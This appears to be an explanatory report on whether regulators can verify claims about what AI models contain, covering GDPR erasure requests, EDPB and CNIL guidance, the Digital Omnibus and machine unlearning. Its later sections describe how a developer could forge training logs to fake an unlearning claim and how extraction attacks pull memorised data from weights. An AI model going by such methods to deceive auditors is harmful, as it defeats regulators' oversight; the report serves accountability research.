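# Legal duties about the contents of AI models that regulators cannot yet verify

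## What these rules ask a regulator to check

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a fairly short program that calculates with them. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights, using an enormous collection of text or images, until the model's predictions are good.

Several legal duties concern what an AI model contains or what went into making it. European privacy law lets people demand that a company erase their personal data, and privacy regulators apply this right to models as well as databases. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect authors' decisions to opt out of data mining. California, the EU and China require developers to disclose some information about their training data. Developers are also under pressure to remove dangerous knowledge, such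 as how to make weapons, from their models. All of this depends on somebody being able to check whether developers have complied.

The developer can always say that it has complied, but verifying that statement is harder. From here on, verification requires that an outsider who does not trust the company be able to establish that the statement is true.

### How text becomes weights

One example is Llama 3, a family of language models whose weights Meta released to the public in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a paper by Meta's own team, reports that the engineers first converted a large amount of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, on average 3.94 characters long in English. In training, the model receives a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for each token that might come next. The training program looks up which token came next, calculates for every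 weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made that token more probable, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. It then repeats the process with more text.

Each training step adjusts the model's weights using many documents at once. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" lists batches of 16 million tokens for its largest model, so a single update reflected as much text as a couple of hundred short novels. Every document slightly changes a great many weights, each of which is also changed by a great many other documents, so nobody can point to the weights that belong to one person or one book.

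A clerk can find a row in a customer database and delete it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, contrasted AI models with such databases in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It wrote that models usually hold no records that anyone could isolate, only parameters that represent probabilistic relationships, but that personal data may remain "absorbed" in those parameters. In *Models in the dark*, a survey of how erasure rights apply to machine learning, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) call it difficult, if not impossible, to identify everything a model holds about one individual. Information that isn't about individuals can be hard to locate too. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) discuss unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if its developer had never used certain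 data, in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*. They point out that developers often want to remove a fact or a concept that has no explicit representation in the model or even in the data.

### What fits in the file

The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. NVIDIA lists the same figure as the minimum memory for running the model at that precision. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.94 characters per token and one byte per character, that is roughly 60 TB of text, or about 3,700 times the size of the model.

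The 60 TB is an estimate, because Meta has not published the data, and part of it was computer code or text in other languages. As a cross-check, Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a public collection of 15 trillion tokens, takes up 44 TB on disk. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives 32 GB for what is evidently the same model and 7 TB for its training data. The 32 GB fits weights of 32 bits each. The 7 TB is harder to explain, because it would mean less than half a byte per token, but even on those figures the data are more than 200 times the size of the model.

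File size also overstates how much the weights can hold. Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings of bits, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range of published estimates at 2 to 4 bits. If the 3.6 figure holds for a model of 8 billion weights, which is far bigger than those in the experiment, the model can store 3.6 GB. That is about two thousandths of a bit for each token of training text, far too little to store all of the text word for word.

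*The Great Gatsby* runs to 270,870 characters, so 3.6 GB could hold about 13,000 novels of that length without compression. That capacity doesn't show whether a model stores any particular item. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the rest.

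The EDPB lists the ratio of training data to parameters among the documentation a company may offer as evidence that its model is anonymous. The ratio shows that the model cannot contain most of the data verbatim, but it shows very little about whether the model contains the particular document, or data about the particular person, in a complaint.

### History, content and ability

Legal duties about models rest on three kinds of claims. Claims about history concern what the developer did, for example that it never trained on a certain novel. Claims about content concern what the weights contain now, for example that they hold no information about a certain person. Claims about ability concern what someone could do with the model, for example that it cannot help a user build a weapon.

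Knowing what a model was trained on, what it has stored or what it can do mostly doesn't let a regulator infer the other two. A developer may have trained on a book that left no recoverable trace in the model, because training keeps so little of most texts. A model may also recite passages from a book its developer excluded, because other people quoted them on pages that were included. Grasshoff and colleagues add that models generate statements about people that no training document contained, through invention or inference, and they conclude that anyone assessing what a model has stored must examine the model rather than its training data. A model's abilities are tied even less closely to the documents it was trained on. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two numbers correctly without ever having seen the sum. Removing the documents that spell out a dangerous procedure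 may therefore leave a model that can work the procedure out.

Most of the duties involve a negative claim, such as that the developer did not use certain data, that the weights do not contain certain material, or that the model cannot do a certain task. A single line in a training log, a memorised page or one successful run of the forbidden task can be enough to refute such a claim.

Morris and colleagues object that even a model's output of a text does not by itself prove that the model stores it, because a user can coax a language model into producing almost any string. The objection is much weaker when the prompt is short and the match is long. Cooper and colleagues gave their models 50 tokens of a book and calculated the chance of getting the next 50 exactly right. Even if a model gave each correct token a 90% probability, it would reproduce the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts.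 A model that reliably reproduces the passage has almost certainly stored it.

Testing cannot prove that no prompt will make a model produce a given output. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows around 10^510 different prompts of 100 tokens, and nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of them. Sampling gives a partial answer: if 3,000 randomly chosen prompts all fail to produce a person's address, we can say with 95% confidence that prompts of that sort succeed less than once in a thousand times. But a person hunting for the address won't choose prompts at random, so the EDPB treats a passed test as evidence of resistance only to the attacks in the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, includes a sample conclusion for a short audit in which the auditor, over three weeks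 of queries, "found no evidence" that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, which leaves open whether it can.

Claims about a model's training history are easier to check in one respect, because the training data make up a finite list and anyone who has the complete list can search it for a title. But the regulator must still verify that the list is complete, and "nothing else went in" is also a claim of absence. Disclosure duties raise the same problem, since a company can easily publish a list of its sources, but an outsider has trouble telling what the list leaves out.

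### The evidence there is

Six kinds of evidence bear on these claims.

- Company records, such as data inventories, training logs and filtering code, can show in detail what the developer recorded about its training, though not what it failed to record.
- Tests of outputs can show that a model does reproduce a text or perform a task, and otherwise only that certain attempts failed.
- Inspection of the weights can reveal memorised material or dormant abilities that queries miss, though no known method turns the weights into an inventory of their contents.
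- Repetition of the training can show whether the recorded data and procedure yield a model like the one in question.
- Cryptographic or hardware proof can show that a particular computation ran on particular data, either through a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical demonstration that reveals nothing else about the data, or through hardware attestation, which is a signature from a secured chip.
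- Signed statements, or attestations, can show who vouches for a claim and will answer for it if it turns out false.

Some of these checks are less reliable, or need more computation, than they sound. Membership inference, one of the tests of outputs, is a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern models have trained on too much data for it to work reliably on an average item. Repeating a training run takes as much computation as the original. Training Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, or about two months on 16,000 specialised AI chips at the speeds Meta reports. The copy would not match exactly either, because training samples and orders the data at random. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*,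 judge that the cryptographic tools must probably become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale.

### Queries, weights and records

How much of this evidence an outsider can gather depends on the access the company grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual terms for these kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send the system queries and read the answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights and internal signals and train the model further. Grey-box access falls between the two. "Outside-the-box" access covers records: training data, source code, documentation and the company's own test results.

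An auditor who can only send queries tests the whole product, including any output filter, which is software that blocks certain answers without changing the model's weights. Casper and colleagues note that such an auditor cannot study the filter separately from the model. A person's address may therefore never appear in an answer but still be stored in the weights, where someone who obtained a copy could extract it. This is why the EDPB wants regulators to consider direct access to the model when they judge whether it is anonymous.

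Regulators need a model's weights to check claims about its content and abilities, but the weights do not settle claims about its history, which call above all for records. Although anyone can download Llama 3 and examine it, Hugging Face notes that its training data are not public and that very little is known about how Meta assembled them. As a rough yardstick, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) suggests that, leaving cost aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

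Outside evaluators usually get much less. Charnock and colleagues report that they can often only query the model, and that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues interpret the code to mean that queries plus minimal information already meet its standard of current "best practice".

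Brundage and colleagues define verification broadly, as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and grade audits by how much the auditor must rely on the company's word. The dates in the last column are their estimates from January 2026, and those for the two highest levels assume that large investments begin soon.

| Level of assurance | What the auditor works with | What can still escape the auditor | Feasible |
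|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries and a little internal information, for weeks | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
| 2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews, for months | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Full weights, training data and detailed logs, for years | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
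| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation and unannounced inspections, continuously | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in the cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

Only the fourth level comes close to verification in the strict sense. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would not rely on the third level when the stakes are very high, and they describe the fourth as infeasible when they wrote. They estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and that audits at the top two levels cost several million dollars a year.

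A regulator handling a complaint has to decide with less evidence than that. When a company says its model is anonymous, the EDPB's approach is to start from the company's documents. If these do not allow the regulator to confirm that the company took effective measures, the regulator may find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, whatever the weights contain. The company bears the burden of proof, so it loses if nobody can establish the facts.

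## Requests to erase personal data under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and has no special rule on erasing data from AI models. A person who wants their details removed from a chatbot relies on the same provisions as someone who wants them removed from a mailing list. The request goes to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. For model training, that is usually the developer.

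### What the regulation requires

Article 17 entitles people to have a controller erase their personal data "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. The two that matter most for AI models are that the controller processed the data unlawfully, and that the person objects to the processing and the controller has no overriding reason to continue. Developers often train on personal data without consent, arguing that they have a "legitimate interest", and the EDPB points out that people have a right to object to processing on that basis. Article 17 has exceptions, for freedom of expression and legal claims among others, but none for technical difficulty or cost. Article 19, which requires controllers to tell everyone who received the data about an erasure, does excuse them if telling them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

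Article 5(2), the accountability principle, requires a controller to follow the regulation's basic principles, such as keeping personal data no longer than necessary, and to be able to demonstrate that it does. Breaches can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Articles 11 and 12(2) deal with controllers that cannot tell whose data they hold. For example, a shop with camera footage of unknown customers doesn't have to collect their names just to answer requests. The right to erasure does not apply if the controller demonstrates that it cannot identify the person asking, unless that person supplies information that makes identification possible. Without that demonstration, Article 12(2) does not permit a refusal on this ground, and the controller must report what it has done about the request within one month, or three months if the matter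 is complex.

### Whether there is anything to erase

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about herself, gets her home address in reply and writes to the developer to have it erased. The developer can search its training files and delete the address there, but may answer that the model's weights contain no personal data, so the GDPR does not apply to them.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that storing a language model does not amount to processing personal data. It reasoned that a model breaks text into tokens and keeps only numerical relationships between them, and that a fragment of a surname carries no information about anybody, unlike an IP address, which European courts have treated as personal data. On this view, people cannot demand erasure from the model itself, but they keep their rights over the training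 files and over the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

Hamburg's position has a practical advantage, because a regulator can inspect files and outputs far more easily than weights. But its argument about tokens is too broad, because it also applies to Llama 3.1 70B, which stores only numerical relationships between tokens and can still recite most of a Harry Potter novel. If a model can reliably reassemble the fragments, it doesn't much help the woman that each one is meaningless alone.

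Five months later, the EDPB took a different view in Opinion 28/2024. The Irish regulator had asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data, and the board said no. In paragraph 31, which contains the remark about data "absorbed" in the parameters, the board concludes that a model is not anonymous whenever someone could obtain information about people in the training data by means reasonably likely to be used. Information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and the EDPB also counts inaccurate data that a model has inferred statistically.

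The board considers that a model cannot be anonymous if it was tuned on recordings of someone's voice in order to imitate it, or built to answer questions about particular people in its training data. Any other model must meet the test in paragraph 43. For every person whose data was used in training, the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must cover all means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. It must also take into account the time, cost and additional information an attacker would need, and the possibility of leaks and unintended reuse of the model.

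The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", and testing for a very low rate would take a lot of work. A run of 3,000 failed prompts is good evidence of a success rate below one in a thousand. By the same arithmetic, a developer would need about three million failures to support a rate below one in a million. It would need that many for each person, unless it could show that results for a sample of people apply to the rest. An average over everyone in the training data can hide higher rates for the people most at risk.

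The French data protection authority, CNIL, notes in its guide *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) that models tend to memorise rare and duplicated records first. One of its examples is a model that predicts lung cancer from patients' location, medical history and habits. If an area has few patients in the data, an attacker might use the model's scores to work out whether one of them has the disease. CNIL considers this warning sign alone enough to require the developer to test the model with simulated attacks. It reaches the same conclusion about a large language model trained on unmodified text from the internet.

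This classification matters greatly to developers. If a developer trains a model on personal data unlawfully but then makes the model anonymous, the EDPB considers that the original breach should not affect the later use of the model, provided that running it involves no personal data. The developer may still be held responsible for the training, but an erasure request no longer applies to the model.

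### Finding one person in the model

The woman has a record of the chatbot's answer, which puts her in a better position than most people who make such requests, but the record doesn't prove that her address is in the model's weights. Many chatbots search the web while answering, so the address may have come from a page the system had just read. The developer can check by repeating the question with web search switched off. If the address still appears in response to short and varied prompts, the model has probably memorised it.

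If the address does not appear, one can conclude much less, and the CNIL warns that a quick test that fails to extract data does not rule out memorisation. The limited capacity of the weights doesn't rule it out either, because a name and address take up about 50 characters, roughly one part in 70 million of the 3.6 GB that a model with 8 billion weights might be able to store.

Shared names create a further difficulty, because a model may have learned facts about dozens of people called Anna Schmidt without clearly separating them in its weights or its answers. The person making the request can help by supplying information such as the web page that gave her address or the prompt that produced it. Article 11 obliges the controller to act on such information if it makes identification possible.

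The French regulator's 2025 guidance on people's rights over AI models allows a developer to refuse a request if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person in its model. This arguably leaves a loophole, because a developer that keeps poor records, deletes its training data or never studies what its model has memorised will find it easier to say that it cannot identify anybody. The people with the least evidence would also be the easiest to turn away, although their data may be just as extractable as anyone else's.

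Article 12(2) narrows the loophole by requiring the developer to demonstrate that it cannot identify the person. How much this helps depends on what evidence the regulator accepts. Failed prompts alone cannot show that a model is anonymous, because the data may still be in it. If a regulator accepted the same evidence as proof that the developer cannot identify a particular person, the developer would owe that person nothing further. To avoid this, the regulator could require a serious search before it accepts a refusal. The developer would have to search the training files, use everything the person has supplied and try at least some of the attacks that the regulator would expect in a test of anonymity.

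### Choosing a remedy

If the developer does find the address, it has four main options: delete the source data and leave the model unchanged, retrain the model without the data, alter the existing weights, or block the address in the chatbot's answers.

Developers commonly delete only the source data. This is cheap and keeps the woman's address out of later models trained on the same files, but it leaves the model already in use unchanged. Such a deletion satisfies Article 17 if the model holds no personal data, as Hamburg's data protection authority believes. Under the EDPB's approach, it is enough only if the developer can show that the particular model is anonymous, which the developer can hardly do after the model has produced her address.

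*Algorithms that forget* (Juliussen, Rui and Johansen, 2023) argues for full retraining. If the new weights are calculated entirely from other data, they cannot have stored anything from the deleted record. But retraining removes only the copies the developer finds. If a local newspaper printed the woman's address and three other sites copied the article, the developer has to find all four copies, including any that misspell her name.

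The main argument against requiring developers to retrain a model for each erasure request is the cost. Training on 16,000 chips for two months, roughly what Meta's largest Llama 3 model required, takes about 23 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, removing one address would cost $46 million, and another request may arrive the next day. The French guidance therefore suggests that developers collect requests and handle them together in periodic retraining. This spreads the cost over many requests, but some people wait months while the old model continues to run, which is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's requirement to erase data "without undue delay".

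Where retraining would be disproportionate, the French regulator accepts other measures, above all output filters. It prefers filters that block personal data in general to a blacklist of people who have complained. A drawback of a blacklist is that the developer must keep a record of the people who wanted their data erased.

Filters on names are also crude. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had earlier falsely described as a convicted criminal. Such a filter also blocks answers about anyone else with the same name. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint the same year on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking all answers about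 the person.

Even a good filter leaves the address in the model's weights, so the filter's value depends on who can obtain the weights. A developer can keep the filter in place if it runs the model only on its own servers. Once it has published the weights, as Meta did with Llama 3, it cannot recall the copies or impose a filter on people who have already downloaded them.

According to the CNIL, if a developer builds a model that is not anonymous into a larger system with robust protection against extraction, such as filters, the use of that system may fall outside the GDPR, although the model itself remains subject to it. The developer must always test the complete system against attacks, and the CNIL recommends that it share enough documentation for customers to check the claim that the GDPR does not apply. Restricting access by contract is not enough by itself.

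Unlearning methods, which alter the weights directly, would avoid the expense of retraining and the weakness of filters if a developer could show that the alteration had worked.

### Showing that it worked

The woman can check the result only by asking the chatbot again. A regulator can also demand documents and access to equipment. The EDPB wants it to examine how the developer chose and filtered its sources, whether the training method limited memorisation, whether engineers followed the planned design, and how the developer tested the finished model.

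Paragraph 55 of the opinion lists attacks that such tests could include. Some are meant to establish whether a person was in the training data or what attributes that person has. Others are meant to make the model regurgitate training text, or to reconstruct records from its behaviour. Because the board treats a passed test as evidence only against the attacks it covered, a regulator can learn little from a 2024 result about a technique that researchers publish in 2026. The level of testing may also depend on who can use the model, since an internal model open to a few employees isn't exposed to the same attackers as one that anybody can download.

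Many of these attacks exist mainly as code from academic papers, which companies and regulators cannot easily run on a commercial model. The French regulator is trying to fix this with a project called PANAME, short for Privacy Auditing of AI Models. It announced the project in June 2025 with France's cybersecurity agency, a government team that specialises in digital platforms and a publicly funded privacy research programme. The partners gave themselves 18 months to build a software library, at least part of it open source, that would standardise tests for personal data in models. A common tool would make results cheaper to obtain and easier to compare, but it would still contain only known attacks.

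Even extensive testing is therefore unlikely to give the regulator certainty that the address is gone. Paragraph 57 of the EDPB's opinion puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the regulator cannot confirm that the developer's measures were effective, it may find a breach of Article 5(2) without extracting any address. If the regulator instead had to prove that personal data remained in the model, it would need a successful extraction, and every failed attempt would count in the developer's favour. The developer would then have an incentive to do little testing and keep even less documentation.

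This shifts the dispute from what the weights contain, which perhaps nobody can determine, to whether the developer took effective measures. That is largely a question about the developer's past conduct, which leaves records such as lists of sources, filtering code, risk assessments and test reports. The developer either holds those records or failed to make them, so it makes sense for the developer to bear the consequences if they are missing. The rule also gives the developer a reason to run tests whose results it might not like.

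This approach also has drawbacks. A developer that did careful work but documented it badly can lose, while one with excellent paperwork may persuade a regulator even though its model leaks personal data. A finding that the developer failed to demonstrate anonymity does not establish that the model contains this woman's address, so that finding alone is not enough to determine what to erase. The regulator must still choose a remedy, which can go as far as ordering the developer to delete the model. The opinion, which guides regulators but does not bind courts, leaves that choice to the national authorities and says only that they would be "in a position" to find a breach.

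### What regulators have done so far

Enforcement has settled little of this. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. In spring 2023 it temporarily blocked ChatGPT and demanded, among other things, that OpenAI let people correct false statements about themselves, or have the data erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI introduced a way to request erasure and said that correction was impossible at the time, and the Garante let the service resume. Much of the evidence that correction was impossible was OpenAI's own statement.

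In December 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed people. It also objected to an unreported data breach and the lack of age checks. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, so it did not decide whether the training was lawful or say what a developer must do to erase someone's data from a model.

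The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. In 2026 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, obtained undertakings (formal promises about their conduct) from ten AI developers. An undertaking can bring changes much faster than years of litigation over a fine, and a developer that breaks one will find it harder to plead ignorance. But it is evidence of what a model contains only to the extent that checks support it.

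### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is considering a rule that would accept something less than removal for the most sensitive data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about matters such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. The EDPB cites a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on data collected in bulk. If the collector cannot separate the sensitive items at the time, a single one brings the whole collection under the prohibition, unless an exception applies. The judgment is especially awkward for AI developers because any large scrape of the internet will contain at least one sensitive item.

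In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an exception for AI as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating draft from February, reproduces the conditions, which are in a new Article 9(5). Developers must take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If they still find such data in their training files or in the model, they must remove it. If removal would take "disproportionate effort", they must instead protect the data effectively and without undue delay, so that it does not contribute to outputs or reach third parties. The exception does not cover developers who need the sensitive data for their purpose.

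The draft's explanatory text gives the removal of memorised data as an example of disproportionate effort when it would require the developer to re-engineer the model. This is close to the normal case for large language models, so developers would probably shield data far more often than they removed it from the weights. The text also assumes that models can memorise personal data, which is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's position.

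Shielding is useful to a regulator because it concerns a system's behavior, which outsiders can test, at least against known attacks. Published weights are a problem here too, because a developer that releases weights containing someone's diagnosis has arguably made the diagnosis available to third parties, regardless of any filter on its own website. The duty to remove data also begins only when the developer "identifies" them, which could reward developers for not looking. The draft tries to counter this by requiring appropriate measures throughout the model's life, so a developer that never searched would have trouble showing that it met the conditions.

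The proposed Article 9(5) sets conditions for an exception to the ban on processing sensitive data, but it would not change Article 17. A home address is not sensitive data under Article 9, so the ordinary rules would still apply to the woman's request. But if legislators accept shielding for a medical diagnosis, developers will surely argue that it must be enough for an address too.

The Council, which represents the member states, kept the rule in the position it adopted on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that the position allows sensitive data in training data only incidentally. Companies must delete what they find or, where deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties. Taken literally, technical impossibility is a stricter threshold than the February draft's disproportionate effort, because a developer can nearly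 always retrain a model if it is willing to pay. White (2026), in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, also lists safeguards for sensitive data in AI training among the changes. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, had opposed the exception when the Commission proposed it, arguing that the existing GDPR was sufficient.

Another part of the Council's position, a new Article 88bis, could affect many more erasure requests. It would state that developers may process personal data for AI on the basis of a legitimate interest. noyb, in *AI* (2026), objects that this would in effect assume that companies' interests override people's rights, and that the safeguards in the text merely repeat existing duties. Cornelißen sees a smaller change, because developers would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned,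 and the right to object would apply to all AI processing. The disagreement matters because a person who objects can demand erasure only if the controller has no overriding grounds to continue processing. If noyb is right, many requests would fail that test before anyone had to examine a model.

None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) notes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. According to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has adopted its own position, and members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the present GDPR continues to apply, and its Article 17 has no exception for data that are too expensive to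 remove.

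## Whether a company can prove that a model has unlearned data

Retraining a large model for every erasure request is so expensive that developers would much rather alter the existing weights. If the developer alters them to remove the woman's address, she and the regulator will want proof that it worked, which requires an exact definition of success.

### A definition of unlearning

A training procedure A takes the training data D and produces a model, M = A(D). The forget set F contains the items that someone wants removed, and the retain set R contains the rest of the data. An unlearning procedure U takes the model and the forget set and returns a new model, U(M, F).

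Ideally, unlearning would produce the model that the developer would have got by training only on the remaining data. But training involves chance, so repeated runs on the same data produce different models. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, therefore defines unlearning as exact if it is as likely to produce any given model as training only on the remaining data would be.

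Approximate unlearning allows some difference. Its most rigorous version, certified unlearning, limits the difference with two numbers, ε and δ. For every set S of possible models,

P(U(M, F) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(R) ∈ S) + δ,

and the same must hold with U(M, F) and A(R) swapped. For example, let S be all the models that answer a certain question with the woman's address. Suppose that retraining without her data would produce such a model once in 1,000 times, by a lucky guess. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, unlearning may produce one at most about 1.1 times in 1,000. With ε = 5 the limit rises to about 150 times in 1,000, so a certificate with a large ε is worth little.

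Exact unlearning is defined by comparison with a retrained model, so it concerns the model's history and doesn't guarantee that the address is gone. If the developer missed a copy of the newspaper article, the address may remain in the model, just as it may after retraining.

Checking directly whether a model meets the definition is hardly practical. An auditor would have to train new models on the retain set, probably many times to see how the results vary, and unlearning is meant to avoid that retraining. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions of this kind "generally not auditable".

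Certificates are also hard to get for neural networks, the models that matter most here. Xue and colleagues note that most certified methods assume a convex loss function, roughly one shaped like a single valley. Neural networks don't meet this condition, although some newer methods don't need it. For language models, developers usually train the model further so that it stops giving certain answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) classifies this as approximate unlearning, which reduces the influence of data without guaranteeing its complete removal.

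### Training in separate shards

A developer can reduce the computation that exact unlearning requires by preparing before training. The best-known method is SISA, short for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". The developer divides the data into shards, trains one model on each and combines their predictions. If the woman's record is in only one shard, the developer retrains only that model. It can save more time by adding each shard's data in slices and saving a copy of the model after each one, so that retraining starts from the last copy saved before her record was added.

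With 20 equal shards, a removal that would cost $46 million by full retraining would cost about $2.3 million, or less with slices. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate, because 20 requests spread at random would affect about 13 of the 20 shards. Removing a single article may also require retraining four models if copies of it sit in four different shards. Each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious handicap for a language model, and the developer has to run all 20 models to answer a question. A developer also can't apply SISA to a model that it has already trained in the usual way.

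SISA makes exact unlearning practical for some models, but an outsider still has to trust the company's claim that it retrained the right shard without the record.

### The same weights from different data

A company could offer a model's new weights as evidence that the model has unlearned data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that weights cannot prove deletion, because training on different data can produce the same weights.

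Each training step uses the average of the adjustments computed for the items in a batch. Different batches can have the same average, just as 4 and 6 have the same average as 3 and 7. If the company can find a batch without the woman's record that gives the same adjustment as the batch with it, training without her record could have produced the same weights. Thudi and colleagues call this substitution "forging".

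They also show why large batches make it easier. Let σ² be the variance of the adjustments for single items, b the number of items in a batch, and ε now a distance between adjustments. The probability that a random batch's average adjustment differs from the overall average by ε or more is at most σ²/(bε²). The averages of two independent batches are therefore within 2ε of each other with a probability of at least (1 − σ²/(bε²))². If σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this probability is at least 81% for batches of 1,000 items and 99.8% for 100,000.

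This undermines any definition that counts a model as unlearned when training without the forget set could have produced its weights. The original model may already meet that definition, in which case the company could "unlearn" the data by doing nothing.

A training log gives an auditor more to check, but a company could forge it. The log contains copies of the weights from successive steps and the batch used at each step. An auditor can repeat a step and check that the result matches the next copy, within a small tolerance. A company that holds the true log has to falsify only the steps that used the woman's record, by substituting batches that lack it but produce nearly the same weights. Thudi and colleagues tested this kind of substitution on LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew substitute batches at random and kept the one that best reproduced the original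 weights. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights were within about 0.000001 of the originals.

Such forgery would probably not fool a careful auditor. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much the results differ when someone honestly repeats a training step. Small differences are normal, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. The errors from published forging methods were often several orders of magnitude larger than this noise, so an auditor who sets the tolerance at the level of the noise would catch them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by proving that suitable substitute data rapidly become scarcer as the tolerance shrinks.

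These replies make logs more credible, but they don't help an auditor who has only the weights. Complete logs would also be enormous. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 GB at two bytes each, and its training took roughly a million steps. Saving a copy after every step would take about 800,000 TB. The company could keep fewer copies, but the auditor would then have to recompute the steps in between.

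Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a company can make about unlearning is that it ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. This gives regulators another reason to examine what the developer did, as the EDPB already proposes. However, even a perfect log doesn't help a developer whose model still produces the address.

### Testing behaviour or inspecting parameters

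Xue and colleagues divide verification methods into behavioural ones, which study a model's responses, and parametric ones, which study its weights or how they were produced.

| Type | Method | What the auditor looks for | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Fingerprints | Responses typical of a model trained on the data | Suitable queries, or marks planted in the data before training |
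| Behavioural | Privacy attacks | Signs that an item was in the training data, or a reconstruction of it | The forgotten data and a strong attack |
| Behavioural | Performance | Poor results on the forgotten data, or slow relearning of them | The forgotten data and a standard of comparison |
| Parametric | Certified unlearning | A mathematical limit on the difference from retraining | A model that fits the assumptions of the proof |
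| Parametric | Reproduction | A log that leads to the same weights without the data | The full log and the computing power to rerun it |

Parametric methods are thought to be typically more reliable, but they often need more computation and access to the model's internals. Behavioural methods suit outsiders better. A user can plant a mark in their own data and later test statistically whether the model still reacts to it. The woman whose address somebody else published could not have planted such a mark.

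The survey also reports that a model can pass one test of unlearning and fail another. A company that chooses its own test can publish the result that suits it. The regulator should therefore choose the tests, preferably after the company has submitted its model.

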